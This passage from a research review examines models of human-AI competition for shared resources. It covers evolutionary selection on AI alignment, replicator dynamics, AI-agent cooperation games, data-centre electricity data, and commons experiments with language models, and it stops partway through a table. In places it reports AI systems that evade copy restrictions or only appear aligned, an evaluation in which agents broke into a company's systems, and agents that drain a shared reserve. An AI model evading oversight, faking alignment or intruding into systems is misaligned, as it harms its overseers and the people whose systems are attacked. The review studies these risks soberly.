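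This protection is limited. The proof rules out a decline to zero but puts no lower limit on how few people remain. It also assumes that AI's influence on people has a maximum and that AI cannot restore itself at all. If AI can restore itself but can't outgrow people without help, neither this proof nor the earlier ones determine what happens to people.

People could instead restrict the copying of AI systems that they judge to be self-directed. But Lo and Zhao find that these restrictions can favour systems that evade them or only appear aligned, and that any alignment they achieve may fade once they end.

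### Testing the assumptions

The formula for the favoured share applies only if the instances of a lineage choose their actions independently, so that 40 per cent of them can help people while the rest do not. Lo and Zhao also analyse the opposite extreme, in which all instances take the same action in each generation, and find that selection then favours either full alignment or none.

With p = 0.02 and c = 0.05, AI systems acting together raises the favoured share from 0.40 to 1 when targeting is perfect and there is no self-restoration. But at s = 0.9 it lowers the share from 0.28 to zero. It also lowers the amount of self-restoration at which alignment disappears, from 41 per cent of what people can do to about 9 per cent. This is a serious qualification, because copies of one AI model may well behave alike. Real systems may fall somewhere between acting independently and all acting together.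 Lo and Zhao mention an OpenAI evaluation in 2026 in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Faster AI development could also reduce the favoured share, even if failures were as frequent per year as before. If companies develop new systems twice as fast, each generation lasts half as long, so its risk of a failure roughly halves. If alignment still takes 5 per cent of an instance's resources in each generation, p/c halves as well.

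In most of their results on coexistence, Lo and Zhao assume that the AI population is always at the favoured share, but selection may take a long time to bring it there. They simulated populations that began with mostly aligned instances and had long-run shares of 0.48, 0.20 and 0.38. Over the first human generation, which spans 50 AI generations, the average share was at least 0.87 in all three cases. The median time to come within 0.05 of the long-run share was between 600 and 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations. That is at least three centuries, and the risk of failure, human targeting and AI's ability to restore itself are unlikely to stay constant for that long. A company could also retrain every copy of a system at once, which would change a lineage's behaviour much faster than selection among lineages would.

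The human side of the model is even simpler. Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed AI harms people, rather than deriving the harm from production or resource use. If the damage d were zero, the required share would be zero or less, and the human population would grow whatever AI did. The equations include no stock of electricity or land, so both populations can grow forever. The damage d therefore has to represent all competition for shared resources, including any shortage that would worsen as both sides grew. The equation also links human numbers directly to conditions, a weakness it shares with the ecological models.

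Lo and Zhao accept that the quantities in their formulas are hard to estimate. They know of no record of past failures from which to calculate p. To see how much the choice of numbers matters, they drew 400,000 random combinations of values from wide ranges, assuming no self-restoration and, at first, no rewards. They then counted how often the favoured share exceeded the required share.

| Ranges used | Combinations with enough alignment |
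|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.4% |
| Lower required share | 5.5% |
| More accurate targeting | 10.4% |
| More frequent failures | 11.9% |
| Alignment uses fewer resources | 20.1% |
| Baseline with a reward of 20 per cent in normal times | 36.4% |
| All four ranges changed, no reward | 99.7% |

Lo and Zhao chose the ranges for illustration, and other ranges could give almost any result between zero and 100 per cent, so the 2.4 per cent is not an estimate of humanity's chances. The comparison between rows is more useful, because it suggests that no single range explains the low baseline figure and that even modest rewards in normal times would make a large difference. The draws also favour people in one respect by assuming that AI depends on them completely. When AI can do a tenth as much to restore itself as people can, selection favours no alignment at all in 95 per cent of the baseline combinations.

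## Can feedback between humans, AI and the resource produce tipping points?

In Lo and Zhao's model, declines in human numbers and AI alignment can reinforce each other. Feedback can also run through the shared resource, because heavy use depletes it and depletion changes the benefit of heavy use. Such loops can create tipping points, where a small change sends a system to a different long-run outcome. The fixed harvest in the first section had a tipping point at a stock of 25, below which the stock ran out.

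### How a strategy spreads

Replicator dynamics are equations for how a strategy spreads when users copy whatever pays better. Suppose the users of a power supply, both human and AI, each draw on it either lightly or heavily, and let x be the share of light users. Then

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (payoff of light use − payoff of heavy use)

The factor x(1 − x) is zero when everyone uses the same strategy, because there is then no one to copy the other strategy from.

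If half the users are light users, the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from the first section give light use an average payoff of 1.5 and heavy use an average of 3, so x falls at 0.25 × 1.5, or about 0.38 per unit of time. Heavy use has the higher payoff at every value of x, so light use dies out.

### One cycle of depletion and recovery

In *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016) made the payoffs depend on the state of the resource, n, which ranges from 0 (depleted) to 1 (rich). They had microbes, vaccination and water use in mind, not AI. In their first example, the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs apply when the resource is rich, and depletion swaps the payoffs of the two strategies.

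| Resource | Own use | Payoff if the other user is light | Payoff if the other user is heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | Light | 3 | 0 |
| Rich | Heavy | 5 | 1 |
| Depleted | Light | 5 | 1 |
| Depleted | Heavy | 3 | 0 |

Some payoffs are, oddly, higher when the resource is depleted, but only the difference between the payoffs for light and heavy use affects the dynamics. When n is between 0 and 1, the model takes a weighted average of the rich and depleted payoffs.

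Light users restore the resource and heavy users degrade it. If a light user restores it twice as fast as a heavy user degrades it, and behaviour and the resource change at comparable speeds, the equations are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 + x)(1 − 2n)

dn/dt = n(1 − n)(3x − 1)

Light use therefore spreads when n is below a half, and the resource recovers when more than a third of users are light. If the system starts with a rich resource and a third of users are light, it goes through a cycle.

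| Resource n | Light users | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | Heavy use pays more, so it spreads and the resource declines |
| 0.5 | 5% | Light use starts to pay more, but there are too few light users to stop the decline |
| 0.1 | 33% | There are now enough light users for the resource to recover |
| 0.5 | 82% | Heavy use starts to pay more again, but the resource is still recovering |
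| 0.9 | 33% | The cycle repeats |

Weitz and colleagues prove that the cycle in this example repeats forever and that its size depends on the starting values. If n starts at 0.99 instead of 0.9, the share of light users swings between 0.5 and 98 per cent. The system does not return to its old cycle after a disturbance, so one bad year can make all later swings larger.

### When the system settles, cycles or collapses

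*Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* (Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay, 2020) describes such systems with four incentives. Each incentive is what a user gains by choosing one strategy over the other in an extreme situation. The paper calls a switch to heavy use a gold rush and a switch to light use an environmental movement.

| Incentive | Resource | Everyone else's use | Gain in the example |
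|---|---|---|---|
| To lead a gold rush | Rich | Light | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| To follow a gold rush | Rich | Heavy | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| To lead an environmental movement | Depleted | Heavy | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| To follow an environmental movement | Depleted | Light | 5 − 3 = 2 |

When all four incentives are positive, the outcome in the model of Weitz and colleagues depends on whether the product of the two incentives to lead is larger than the product of the two incentives to follow. If it is larger, the swings die out and the system settles at a mixture of light and heavy use. If it is smaller, the swings grow, and the system spends longer and longer near each extreme before it jumps to the next. In the example both products are 2, so the swings neither grow nor shrink.

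Weitz and colleagues conclude that avoiding a tragedy of the commons requires a reward for restraint when the resource is depleted and others are still using it heavily. Without that reward, a depleted resource with only heavy users is a stable state, and the system can collapse for good. Electricity may not meet this condition. A shortage raises the price, which rewards a household for cutting back, but a data centre that earns more from each unit of power than it pays would keep drawing heavily.

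Another of their examples has tipping points in behaviour. Its incentives are 0.5 to lead a gold rush, 0.25 to follow one, 0.25 to lead an environmental movement and 1.5 to follow one. Suppose users change their behaviour much faster than the resource changes. If nearly everyone is a light user, heavy use becomes the better choice only when n rises above 0.75. If nearly everyone is a heavy user, light use becomes the better choice only when n falls below 0.5. Between those levels either behaviour can persist, depending on what users did before. In the full model the switch comes even later, because users switch by copying others and hardly anyone is using the other strategy.

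### Resources that renew themselves

The resource in that model changes only through what users do to it. Tilman and colleagues add resources that regrow or decay by themselves. For a stock m that regrows logistically, their equation is

dm/dt = r × m × (1 − m/k) − q × m × [e_L × x + e_H × (1 − x)]

The first part is the regrowth rule from the first section. In the second, e_L and e_H are the efforts of light and heavy users, and q converts effort into harvest.

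Suppose r is 0.4, k is 100, and the stock loses 10 per cent per unit of time if all users are light and 30 per cent if all are heavy. The stock settles at 75 with only light users and at 25 with only heavy ones. If harvesting is profitable only when the stock is above 60, users increase their effort when the stock is above that level and reduce it when the stock is below. The stock then settles at 60, with 70 per cent of users light.

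Tilman and colleagues prove that this system does not swing between boom and collapse. In simple harvesting, the gain from switching is the same whether or not others have switched, so the products of the leading and following incentives are equal. That is not enough for a cycle when the resource has its own dynamics. Cycles become possible if a method of harvesting gets more efficient as more users adopt it, because this strengthens the incentive to follow. Heavy use of computing might work this way, since each new user can draw on software and skills that earlier users developed.

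Speed matters too. For a resource such as clean air, which recovers as pollution decays, the state n simply moves towards the share of light users:

dn/dt = s × (x − n)

where s is the speed of the response. In one of their examples, the incentives to lead a gold rush and an environmental movement are 2 and 1, and the incentives to follow them are 1 and 3. The steady state has 58 per cent light users. It is stable if s is above about 0.065, while below that value the system cycles. A slow resource reflects past behaviour, so users keep increasing or reducing their use for too long, as the AI side did in the first section.

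With other incentives, a slow response by the resource can determine which extreme the system ends in. Tilman and colleagues simulate a case in which universal light use is always stable, but a mixture with 41 per cent light users can also persist if the resource responds quickly. When it responds slowly, the swings around the mixture grow, and every starting point leads to universal light use. If the incentives for light and heavy use are swapped, a slow response leads to universal heavy use from every starting point.

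When users have no incentive to be the first to switch strategies in either direction, both extremes are stable and the starting point determines which one the system reaches. The system then has a tipping point even though every user responds only to present payoffs.

None of these users looks ahead. A farsighted user might hold back before the resource declined, as the players in the fish war do. *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026) takes up a different limitation, that replicator dynamics omit users who adapt their behaviour to their own earlier interactions.

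### AI agents that always help, and AI agents that discriminate

In the models so far, humans and AI form one population that follows one rule. Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023) separate them in *Discriminatory or Samaritan* to study how AI agents with fixed behaviour affect human cooperation. A "Samaritan" AI agent cooperates with everyone, while a "discriminatory" one cooperates only with people who cooperate. The AI agents make up a constant share α of the population and recognise people's intentions perfectly. The model has no resource, so it covers only the link between AI behaviour and human behaviour.

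In each encounter, a cooperator pays c to give the other side b. People compare payoffs and tend to copy whoever does better. The imitation strength β measures how much payoffs influence them, so at β = 0 they copy at random. With Samaritan AI and a very large population, the share x of humans who cooperate changes according to

dx/dt = (1 − x) × [α/(1 + e^(βc)) − (1 − α) × x × tanh(βc/2)]

The term with α alone stands for human defectors who start to copy an AI agent. The other term in the brackets is the net loss of human cooperators, who see defectors doing better. The function tanh(βc/2) rises from 0 towards 1 as β increases.

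All humans end up cooperating if the bracket is still positive when x reaches 1. This requires

α > 1 − e^(−βc)

(The paper also prints a shorter formula for this critical share, but it does not follow from the general one and would make the critical share fall as β rises.) The benefit b does not affect the result, because Samaritan AI gives it to cooperators and defectors alike.

With discriminatory AI, a person who cooperates loses c in every encounter but receives b from every AI agent. Cooperation therefore spreads if αb is greater than c and dies out if αb is less than c. With b = 2 and c = 1, the critical share of AI agents is one half, regardless of the imitation strength.

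| Imitation strength β | Critical share, Samaritan AI | Critical share, discriminatory AI | Human cooperation with 10% Samaritan AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% | 6% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 50% | 0.1% |

So unconditional help works better when people give little weight to payoffs, and discrimination works better when they give them a lot. With these values, the two critical shares are equal at a β of about 0.7. Booker and colleagues find the same pattern in calculations for 100 humans. In simulations where agents interact only with neighbours on a grid or network, Samaritan AI again raises cooperation a lot when imitation is weak and very little when it is strong.

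Samaritan AI affects human cooperation only because people copy it and its behavior never changes. If people never copied AI agents, the term with α alone would disappear and human cooperation would die out, however generous the AI agents were. The model assumes that people copy an AI agent as readily as they copy another person with the same payoff. But someone who sees a chatbot behave generously might reasonably think that generosity is easier for a chatbot, and so be less likely to copy it.

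### AI agents that copy people

Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, compare three policies for AI agents in a game with groups of five. Each member can pay 1 into a common pot, which the game multiplies by r and divides equally among all five. With N other contributors, the payoffs are

contributor: r × (N + 1)/5 − 1

non-contributor: r × N/5

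A contribution returns r/5 to the person who makes it. An individual therefore gains by contributing only if r is above 5, although the group gains whenever r is above 1.

The researchers simulated 1,024 players, each with its own probability of contributing, over 10,000 generations. Players with higher scores had more descendants. AI agents replaced some of each player's four neighbours, with a probability ρ that the researchers varied from 0 to 1.

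- When AI agents always had to contribute, players were no more willing to contribute than before. The number of other contributors raises both payoffs by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the choice.
- When each player controlled the AI agents around it, players evolved to make the agents contribute, but the value of r at which they contributed themselves did not change.
- When AI agents copied the player, players began to contribute at much lower values of r.

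The formula for the copying policy follows from counting contributions. A player who contributes also brings in 4ρ copied contributions on average. Contributing therefore pays if r × (1 + 4ρ)/5 is at least 1, or

r ≥ 5/(1 + 4ρ)

The minimum r falls from 5 to 2.5 if a quarter of the neighbours are AI agents, and to about 1.7 if half are. The simulations matched this prediction.

Mandatory cooperation fails in these simulations because players never copy AI agents, whereas Samaritan AI sometimes works in the model of Booker and colleagues. Like discriminatory AI, AI that copies people works because people get more from it if they cooperate.

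Both models also assume that people give up nothing for the AI agents' cooperation. Suppose r is 3 and half the neighbours copy the player. By contributing 1 unit, the player brings 3 units into the pot and gets back 9/5, or 1.8. If the player owned the two AI agents and had to supply their contributions too, it would give up 3 units to get 1.8. In general, the threshold would return to r = 5 and copying would not lower it. When AI agents and people share a limited resource, somebody has to lose out for the AI agents to show restraint, and the agents' owners may not be willing to accept that loss.

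Hintze and Adami acknowledge that perfect copying is an idealisation. Their simulations also score only one player per game, so each AI agent has only one person to copy. An agent that shared a power supply with four people who behaved differently from one another would need a rule for whom to copy, and each of the four would have less influence over it.

### Conditional mutualism

The models above describe human behaviour in detail but keep AI simple. In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence*, Somyajit Chakraborty lets humans, AI and the institutions that govern them all change. (This is probably the paper that Lo and Zhao cite as Chakraborty (2026).) The desired outcome is "conditional mutualism", in which humans and AI benefit each other under rules that limit AI development and make mistakes reversible.

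The general model defines a score J that adds up safety, mutual benefit, reversibility and AI's freedom to develop, and subtracts conflict. Every variable then changes in whatever direction raises J fastest. With a single variable x, the equation has the form

dx/dt = b − a × x − x³

Here b is outside support, and a equals the damping from self-limits, governance and conflict penalties, minus mutual benefit. In the full model, x and b are lists of numbers, and a is a table (matrix) of how strongly each variable affects every other.

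If damping is stronger than mutual benefit, a is positive and the system reaches the same steady state from every starting point. If a is −1 and b is 0, the system has stable steady states at −1 and 1, with a tipping point at 0. Strong mutual benefit with weak governance can therefore make the outcome depend on where the system starts. For the full model, Chakraborty proves that the system reaches a single steady state from every starting point if a certain condition holds, and shows that stronger governance makes this condition easier to meet.

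In the theorem, any steady state counts as a "coexistence equilibrium", whether or not people do well there. With a = 1 and b = 0, for example, the variable for human viability would settle at zero. Because J can never fall, the model also can't produce cycles like those of Weitz and colleagues. And because every variable follows the gradient of J, each unit of AI affects human growth exactly as much as each unit of human viability affects AI growth. Neither side can therefore gain from an interaction that harms the other, so the model leaves out the exploitation that the paper warns about.

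Chakraborty simulates a smaller system with four variables: human viability H, AI development A, governance G and conflict C. He describes its equations in words. Mutual benefit raises H and A, governance reduces conflict and helps recovery, self-limits prevent unbounded growth, and conflict grows when the relationship is unequal or weakly governed. A coexistence index is high when H, A and G are all high and C is low. A domination index measures how far AI's advantage exceeds human viability and governance.

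| Setting | Coexistence index | Domination index | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline governance | 0.991 | 0 | 0.060 |
| No governance | 0.320 | 0.452 | 0.374 |
| Excessive governance | 0.352 | 0 | 0.207 |

He then ran the baseline model from 1,225 starting points, combining 35 levels of AI development with 35 levels of governance. Of these, 52.5 per cent ended in coexistence, 40.5 per cent in AI domination, and 7 per cent in "low-benefit lock-in", where neither side gains much. The starting level of AI development mattered most. Low and moderate levels led to coexistence at most levels of governance, while high levels led to domination, with a narrow band of lock-in between them.

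The theorem about a single steady state can't apply to a system with three outcomes, and Chakraborty accepts that his theorems don't map the cases with several steady states. The simulations also have separate settings for how much humans and AI gain from each other, which the general equation doesn't seem to allow. The simulations therefore illustrate the theory but don't test its proofs.

Several of the results are built into the equations. Removing governance increases conflict because the model assumes that governance reduces conflict. Excessive governance scores badly partly because it holds back AI development, which directly raises the coexistence index. A reader who cared only about human viability and avoiding domination might rank the settings differently.

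It is less obvious from the assumptions where the tipping points lie, or that more mutual benefit on the AI side helps only up to a point, after which domination increases. In the shock tests, fast recovery is not always a good sign, because without governance the system returns quickly to a state of high conflict.

Both findings depend on the chosen coefficients, and Chakraborty says that the simulations are stress tests of a stylised model, not measurements of real societies. The 52.5 per cent figure is even less informative because it also depends on the range of the grid. If the grid had covered only the lower half of the AI levels, most starting points would probably have led to coexistence, even with the same equations and tipping points.

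## What evidence is there for the quantities the models need?

Most of the numbers in the other models, like Chakraborty's coefficients, are invented or assumed. Some of these quantities have been measured. Electricity use is the best documented, and experiments with language models give some idea of how AI systems treat a shared stock and weigh the future. There is much less evidence about what AI systems want or how long they could keep running without people.

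### Electricity

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body whose estimates are widely used, estimates in *Energy demand from AI* that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's total. Their use had grown by 12 per cent a year for five years. They used 485 TWh in 2025, and the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects 950 TWh for 2030, about 3 per cent of world demand. These figures cover all data centres, including those that handle email and store photographs. Electricity use in AI-focused data centres grew by 50 per cent in 2025.

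So far this growth has not reduced other users' total consumption. World electricity demand rose by 3 per cent in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Data centres accounted for 70 TWh of the increase of roughly 830 TWh, so all other users together consumed about 760 TWh more than the year before. China accounted for 58 per cent of the world increase, and the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* reports that electricity use in China's buildings and transport rose.

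But world totals can hide displacement. The IEA describes the local effects of data centres as "far more pronounced" than their share of world use. A new data centre can raise electricity prices where supply is tight, because it requires new power stations and lines, or lower them where there is spare capacity, because it makes fuller use of existing equipment. Even a price rise doesn't show who used less electricity. To find out, researchers would have to compare electricity use near new data centres with use in similar places that have none.

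The immediate bottleneck is often equipment. Some American developers plan to generate their own power from gas because grid connections are slow. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of such capacity by 2030, mostly in the United States. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 per cent in 2025, and turbines are now in short supply. A turbine that goes to a data centre can't go to a public utility, so people and AI may compete for equipment before any competition appears in electricity use, and a model with only one resource R would leave this out.

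The IEA also provides figures relevant to how much AI might add to the energy supply (g in the ecological model). It estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules (EJ) by 2035, or 3 per cent of the energy the world's final users consume. That is nearly four times the electricity projected for all data centres in 2030. But these savings require companies and governments to remove barriers to using AI, and faster economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent over the same period. The two effects are similar in size, so it isn't clear whether AI will free more energy than it takes.

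### Fifteen per cent a year

A growth rate measured over a few years gives dramatic results when a model extends it over centuries. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, assume that energy demand from AI grows by 15 per cent a year and all other demand by 2 per cent. In their system-dynamics simulation, which tracks stocks of fuel and generating capacity, solar panels cover the Earth's surface by about 2100. Deuterium, a form of hydrogen in seawater that could fuel fusion power stations, runs out in 2200.

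A short formula explains most of this. If energy use starts at D a year and grows at a rate r, total use after t years is (D/r) × (e^(rt) − 1). A fuel stock F therefore runs out after

t = ln(1 + r × F/D)/r

Nachtrieb and Smith put F at 15.8 trillion EJ, nearly all of it in deuterium. Their depletion table applies a single growth rate to all the world's energy use, 633 EJ a year, although AI accounts for only a small part of it. Applying the formula to the 1.5 EJ that data centres used in 2024 gives somewhat later depletion dates.

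| Use that grows | Growth per year | Years until the fuel runs out |
|---|---|---|
| All energy, 633 EJ | 2% | 1,000 |
| All energy, 633 EJ | 15% | 147 |
| Data centres, 1.5 EJ | 15% | 187 |
| Data centres, 1.5 EJ | 5% | 540 |

The size of the stock hardly matters. At 15 per cent growth, ten times as much deuterium would last only 15 years longer.

An assumed growth rate of 15 per cent a year is reasonable for the next few years, since the IEA's projection for data centres implies about 14 per cent a year to 2030. Nachtrieb and Smith mention several things that could slow growth later, including higher energy prices, more efficient hardware and a shortage of training text. But they keep both growth rates constant in the simulation, which becomes unrealistic. By their own formula for waste heat, if AI's energy use grew by 15 per cent a year from 1.5 EJ, it would heat the Earth's surface to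 the boiling point of water by about 2130, some 70 years before the deuterium runs out in the simulation.

Nachtrieb and Smith also project that AI will use as much electricity as the rest of the world by about 2050, but their starting share and two growth rates give about 2056. The starting share, 1.5 per cent, is the IEA's figure for all data centres. If AI's true share were a third of that, parity would come about eight years later.

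In the simulation, non-AI demand grows by 2 per cent a year whatever AI does, which matters more for human-AI competition. The simulation can therefore suggest when the combined supply would fail under constant growth, but not who would go short first.

### Language models that share a stock

GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether AI agents can preserve a shared resource. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) describes its rules. Five copies of one language model play fishers on a lake. Each month they choose their catches privately, learn what the others took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to a limit of 100 tonnes, and the fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5 tonnes.

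A full lake can supply each agent with 10 tonnes a month for as long as the game lasts. If each takes 15 instead, the remaining 25 tonnes double to 50, and the agents can empty the lake in the second month.

In the original experiments, only the largest models, such as GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, reliably kept the fishery going for all 12 months. Curvo and colleagues repeated part of the study, with three runs per setup, and also found that large models succeeded. Smaller ones failed unless the prompt told them how much everyone could take before the stock began to shrink. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), most failures in the original study occurred because the models couldn't reason about the long-term effects of fishing. The weaker models' overfishing may therefore be better evidence of their limited ability to calculate those effects than of their preferences.

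Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, tested newer models on a shared energy reserve. Four copies of one model each play a household that produces electricity by day and needs it at night. Each agent's prompt includes an instruction to maintain its own supply and a warning that heavy use of the reserve can reduce later capacity for everyone. The agents can't communicate.

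The reserve holds up to 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and renews logistically, fastest when it is half full. After using their own stored power, the four agents together need another 11 kWh from it per round. The researchers varied only the speed of renewal and ran each model ten times at each speed, with 24 rounds per run. The table gives the average percentage by which the reserve fell short of the level where it renews fastest.

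| Maximum renewal per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10 kWh | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39% | 46% | 58% |

The agents preserved the reserve when renewal could cover their needs and overused it when it couldn't. At the slowest renewal rate, 29 of the 30 runs nearly emptied the reserve. More reasoning effort reduced Gemini's shortfall from 46 to 10 per cent but didn't clearly change the shortfalls of the other two models.

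Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call this overuse self-defeating, because the agents that drained the reserve were the ones that needed it later. But to conserve it at the slowest renewal, the agents would have had to switch off about 1.8 kWh of demand per round, or 44 kWh over the whole run. Under the researchers' payoff formula, that is equivalent to buying 22 kWh from the public grid. The agents that drained the reserve bought between 17 and 40 kWh on average, depending on the model, and also lost whatever demand they switched off. Much of the harm from an empty reserve would therefore have come after round 24, and the agents didn't know when the run would end.

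### Rules, conversation and human players

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) extended GovSim by letting five agents write and vote on their own rules. The agents could fine anyone who caught too much, transfer resources or expel a member. Self-government raised the share of runs in which all five survived by 22.5 percentage points when fish were abundant. This advantage disappeared when the lake could no longer feed all five. The agents proposed laws that would have saved the group, including laws to remove members, but voted them down.

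This result is relevant to any agreement between people and AI over a shared supply. An agreement that works while there is enough for everyone may fail in a shortage, when it has to determine who loses access.

*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) compares groups of people with groups of language-model agents in a game where both gather apples that regrow. The AI groups used up the apples before step 250. Human groups then played a harder version, with slower regrowth and 1,000 steps, and generally kept the resource going. The AI groups didn't play the longer game because they had already failed the shorter one.

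Communication changed the human groups' overall results very little. Groups that could talk ate slightly less on average, and the researchers suggest that these groups may have deliberately limited a bot's access to the apples. If so, talking helped people act together against the bot.

Experiments in which people and language models draw on the same stock are hard to find, but researchers have mixed people with simpler programs in other games. Han and colleagues review experiments in which a few bots that behaved randomly improved coordination in networks of people, and bots that always cooperated stabilised cooperation among people. These bots didn't compete with people for anything they needed. Han and colleagues also list how short experiments relate to long-run dynamics as an open question.

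### Why role-played fishing is weak evidence

The fish an AI system catches in GovSim don't give it more computing power or keep it running longer, and a collapsed fishery has no effect on it once the game ends. The experiment measures how the system plays a fisher, which may differ from how it would act with a real budget for electricity or chips.

The researchers also supply the objective. In the energy experiment, the agents try to protect their own supply because they were prompted to. Their behaviour shows how well they pursue that goal in a shared environment, but the competition models also require evidence of which goals AI systems would pursue without such a prompt. A language model's training data probably includes many accounts of the tragedy of the commons, so the model may recognise the exercise and give the answer it associates with it.

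Companies still decide how many data centres to build, so an AI agent's restraint in a game is also poor evidence of whether its developer will buy more servers. The experiments are more informative about the narrower risk that agents managing a real shared resource might deplete it without anyone intending it.

### Ability to finish long tasks is not patience

METR's time horizon measures how long a task would take a skilled person if an AI system completes it half the time. It doesn't measure the system's discount factor, which is the weight it gives future payoffs relative to present ones. An investment program with a few lines of code could weight income in 50 years almost as heavily as income today, yet fail at any task that takes a person ten minutes, while a system that can complete a month's work might still always choose the quickest profit.

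A system that loses track of a long plan may behave as if it were impatient, however much it values the result. A rising time horizon therefore removes one obstacle to farsighted behaviour, but a modeller can't infer the discount factor from it.

*EconEvals* (2025) tried to measure time preference directly by asking 16 language models to choose for a user between 100 dollars now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. It calculated an annual interest rate for each model from the sums at which the model switched between the two options. The rates ranged from 3.8 per cent for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which correspond to yearly discount factors of roughly 0.96 and 0.9. Newer models weren't always more patient, since Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a rate of 11.3 per cent.

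Most models chose fairly consistently, and naming the user had little effect on the six that the researchers tested further. But the models were choosing on behalf of someone else, and a sensible adviser would consider market interest rates. When the prompt specified a rate between 1 and 20 per cent, 15 of the models followed it in at least 94 per cent of choices, so a user can partly set these models' discount factor with one sentence.

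Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard questionnaire and found that language models discounted the future three to eight times less steeply than people. Under the questionnaire's usual formula, a sum received after t days is worth 1/(1 + kt) of its amount now. A payment of 100 dollars in 30 days is therefore worth 72 dollars now at the human k of about 0.013, and 87 dollars at a k of 0.005, the upper limit for the models.

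However, extrapolating these results to a year implies that the models treat 100 dollars paid in a year as worth only about 40 to 60 dollars today, compared with roughly 90 to 96 dollars in *EconEvals*. The studies used different models and questions, but the gap is too large for a modeller to simply pick one figure.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models take a deadline into account. The models chose between 20,000 dollars in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years. Only the first option could pay out in time, yet a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, chose the larger sum about half the time, apparently because of the order of the options. Of 30 models, only some leading commercial ones chose correctly in at least 95 per cent of cases. The researchers could also shift the small model's preferences by adding a pattern to its internal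 activity, which multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4.

Other evidence casts doubt on whether language models have stable time preferences to measure. A person with ordinary time preferences becomes more willing to wait as the reward for waiting grows. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested did not show this pattern. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model explained one of its answers by writing that it had no personal preferences or use for money and had estimated what people would commonly choose. This explanation may not describe how the model produced the answer, but if it is roughly right, the questionnaire measured the model's estimate of human patience.

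Behaviour in the energy experiment suggests the opposite. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated how self-interested players would use the reserve at different discount factors. These players preserved it at a factor of 0.95 per round but drained it at 0.90 when it renewed too slowly. The language models' results resembled those of players with factors of 0.90 to 0.92.

The factor of 0.91 looks similar to the yearly factor of 0.9 from *EconEvals*, but a round in the energy experiment lasts only a day and a night. At 0.91 per day, a benefit a month away keeps about 6 per cent of its value, and one a year away keeps almost none. The researchers don't claim to have found an internal discount factor, because poor planning, a partial understanding of renewal or a failure to coordinate could produce the same depletion. A modeller who used 0.91 for AI without checking the length of a period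 could make it either moderately patient or extremely impatient.

### Objectives and independence from people

Another test in *EconEvals* comes closer to measuring an objective. A language model assigns tasks to four workers over 30 periods and must balance the company's revenue against equal pay, without being told how much weight to give each. Equal pay lowers revenue by roughly 30 per cent. On a scale from 0 (choosing equality) to 1 (choosing revenue), GPT-4.1 scored 0, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 0.69, and all the other models scored below 0.35.

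An average can be misleading even here. Claude 4.1 Opus averaged 0.19, but every one of its runs scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8. A model that used the average would describe the system as moderate, when it favoured equality in some runs and revenue in others.

This test doesn't measure w, the weight on human welfare in the earlier example, because a language model assigning tasks gives up nothing of its own either way. Measuring w would require an AI system that has its own goal and can either use a resource for that goal or leave it to people. Even then, the result might not hold for a later version of the system or if more were at stake.

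Lo and Zhao's model represents AI's ability to maintain itself by the ratio of what AI can restore after a failure to what people can restore. The available facts mostly describe AI's dependence on human industry. The IEA expects a shortage of the memory used in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027, and notes that a small number of producers supply some critical inputs for power equipment. AI already helps to monitor grids and reduce unexpected failures, but this doesn't show that it can repair a fault without human help.

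Researchers could estimate the ratio by shutting down part of a data centre and comparing how much capacity AI systems and human technicians each restore. The result would depend on the kind of failure. The ratio might be near 1 for crashed software, which AI might restart as well as any technician, but near 0 for a burnt-out transformer, which AI might be unable to replace. Lo and Zhao's formula combines all failures into one number, so researchers would also need to know how often each kind occurs.

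## How much of a model's long-run conclusion comes from its assumptions?

Even if researchers could measure all these quantities today, they would still have to choose equations to project them into the future. Several equations can fit the same early data and then lead to very different outcomes. Better measurements also won't correct assumptions built into a model's structure, such as treating humankind as one player.

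### The same early data, different futures

Suppose AI systems use 1 unit of electricity in year 0 and about 50% more each year than the year before. The table compares an exponential curve, e^(0.4t), with two logistic curves, one with a ceiling of 1,000 units and a growth rate of 0.401, and the other with a ceiling of 100 units and a growth rate of 0.41.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 100 |
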